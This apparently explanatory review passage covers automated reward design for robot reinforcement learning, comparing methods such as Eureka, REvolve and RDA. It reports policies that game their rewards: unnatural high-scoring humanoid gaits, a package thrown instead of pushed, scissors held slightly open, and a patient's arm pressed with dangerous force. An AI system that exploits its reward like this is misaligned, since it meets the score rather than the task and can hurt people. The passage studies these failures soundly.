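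*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards for this task. After a million training steps with each, the best reward produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

The study compares Eureka and five related methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Within each set of tasks, every method used the same training algorithm. Five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which develops several groups of rewards in parallel, performed best overall, and none of the other methods consistently beat the rest.

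The researchers also tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation
- summarising the feedback it receives
- ranking rewards by task success
- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own training reward

The researchers then tried 24 combinations of simple choices on four tasks. The resulting method and a close variant ranked first and second overall, even excluding the tasks used for development.

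Later rounds of a language model's search for reward functions brought smaller gains. The researchers suggest this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the model mainly adjusts the weights instead of changing the structure. The adjustments didn't bring the rewards closer to those written by the benchmarks' designers. On ten manipulation tasks, the distance between the two fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten.

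### High scores from strange behaviour

An automated search is only as good as the score it uses to choose between rewards. In the same study, two of the researchers rated videos of the trained robots without knowing which method had trained each one. Of 67 policies for making a humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

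The humanoids that scored poorly also looked unnatural, and 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on these tasks were the lowest possible. A high score therefore doesn't require natural movement, but the ratings don't show that optimizing the score made the movement worse. The researchers also wrote simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place. These earned comparable rewards, so the fault lies in the benchmark's reward and not just in the training.

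Unnatural movement can also be dangerous. In a simulation of a robot scratching a patient's itch, a high-scoring policy pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents RDA, a method meant to catch such behaviour. RDA splits an instruction into subtasks, has a model rate videos of the robot attempting each one, and revises the reward to fix what went wrong. On four humanoid tasks, RDA had a success rate of 42% and Eureka's was slightly higher. But RDA scored 0.70 for following the instructions and Eureka 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1.

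In one task, the humanoid had to walk to a package and push it to a target. Under Eureka's policy, it threw the package instead. RDA's first policy made it lean on the package with its torso, which also got the package to the target but scored only 0.30 for following the instructions. Later revisions raised the score to 0.68.

A language model gave these scores, and it may miss some of the same flaws as the model that guided RDA. *A Bird's-Eye View* found that its video judge was least reliable for high-scoring policies. For those policies, the judge's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for human raters. A search guided by such a judge may therefore fail to distinguish good policies from very good ones.

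### How often generated rewards fail

*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) counts two kinds of failure among generated rewards for 20 robot-hand tasks. In the first, the reward gave no useful signal, and both reward and success stayed near zero. In the second, the agent earned a high reward but failed the task. URDP, a more recent method, also searches for good weights statistically.

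| Method | No useful signal | High reward, failed task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

In one task, a robot had to open a pair of scissors. The language model rewarded it for how open they were, and the robot collected this reward by holding them slightly open. In another task, a reward for the speed at which a pot rose made learning too noisy, although it seemed relevant to lifting the pot.

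These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and they describe individual rewards, not the final result of a search. Nearly a third of Eureka's rewards failed, but a search that tries many rewards and ranks them by task success can discard the failures. The failures then mainly waste training, unless the success measure shares the reward's flaw.

Yang and colleagues try to avoid that waste by removing misleading terms in advance. They train policies with many random combinations of weights and use the results to estimate which terms affect success. When a language model writes a reward for a new task, it must give a weight of 0 to any term with no estimated effect. On six new tasks, the best of these rewards reached an average success rate of 85% without any revision. When the language model instead guessed which terms mattered, the average fell to 9%.

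Well-chosen reward terms can still fail if they don't fit the rest of the task. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, warn that generated code may run without errors but produce a task the agent can't learn, because its states, actions, rewards and termination rules don't match. For example, a survival bonus for a walking robot does little good if the episode continues after the robot falls. Their method makes language models design these parts in a fixed order, so the reward can use only what the earlier steps defined.

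### Alternatives to a fixed sum

Some designers multiply terms instead of adding them. In the package task, RDA eventually multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by a measure of whether both hands were touching it, so the humanoid earned nothing for moving the box unless both hands were on it. When the terms are added, the humanoid can make up for lost hand-contact reward by pushing faster with its torso.

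Multiplying terms doesn't make up for missing ones, though. The humanoid benchmark that rewarded hopping backwards already multiplied terms for posture, speed and effort. The terms also need a suitable baseline. Under a plain progress reward, a parked delivery car scores 0. If a crash multiplied all the car's progress by 0, crashing would score the same as staying parked, so setting off would be worthwhile however small the chance of arriving.

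Constrained methods replace the crash weight with a limit on the crash rate, but the designer still has to choose the limit. The designer can also vary the weights during training and include them in the car's observations, as Sisask and colleagues did with the collision weight. Doing the same with the jerk weight could let each passenger choose between a faster and a smoother ride. This method lets people choose the weights after training and change them more easily, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

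A designer can also use fewer terms. Cornelisse and colleagues' simulated cars learned to drive with only a reward for reaching a goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road, but the goals were close enough for the cars to reach by accident. On the 12 tabletop tasks that Lee and colleagues tested, agents succeeded 17% of the time with a reward for success alone, 74% with dense rewards written by people, and 90% with RDA's rewards.
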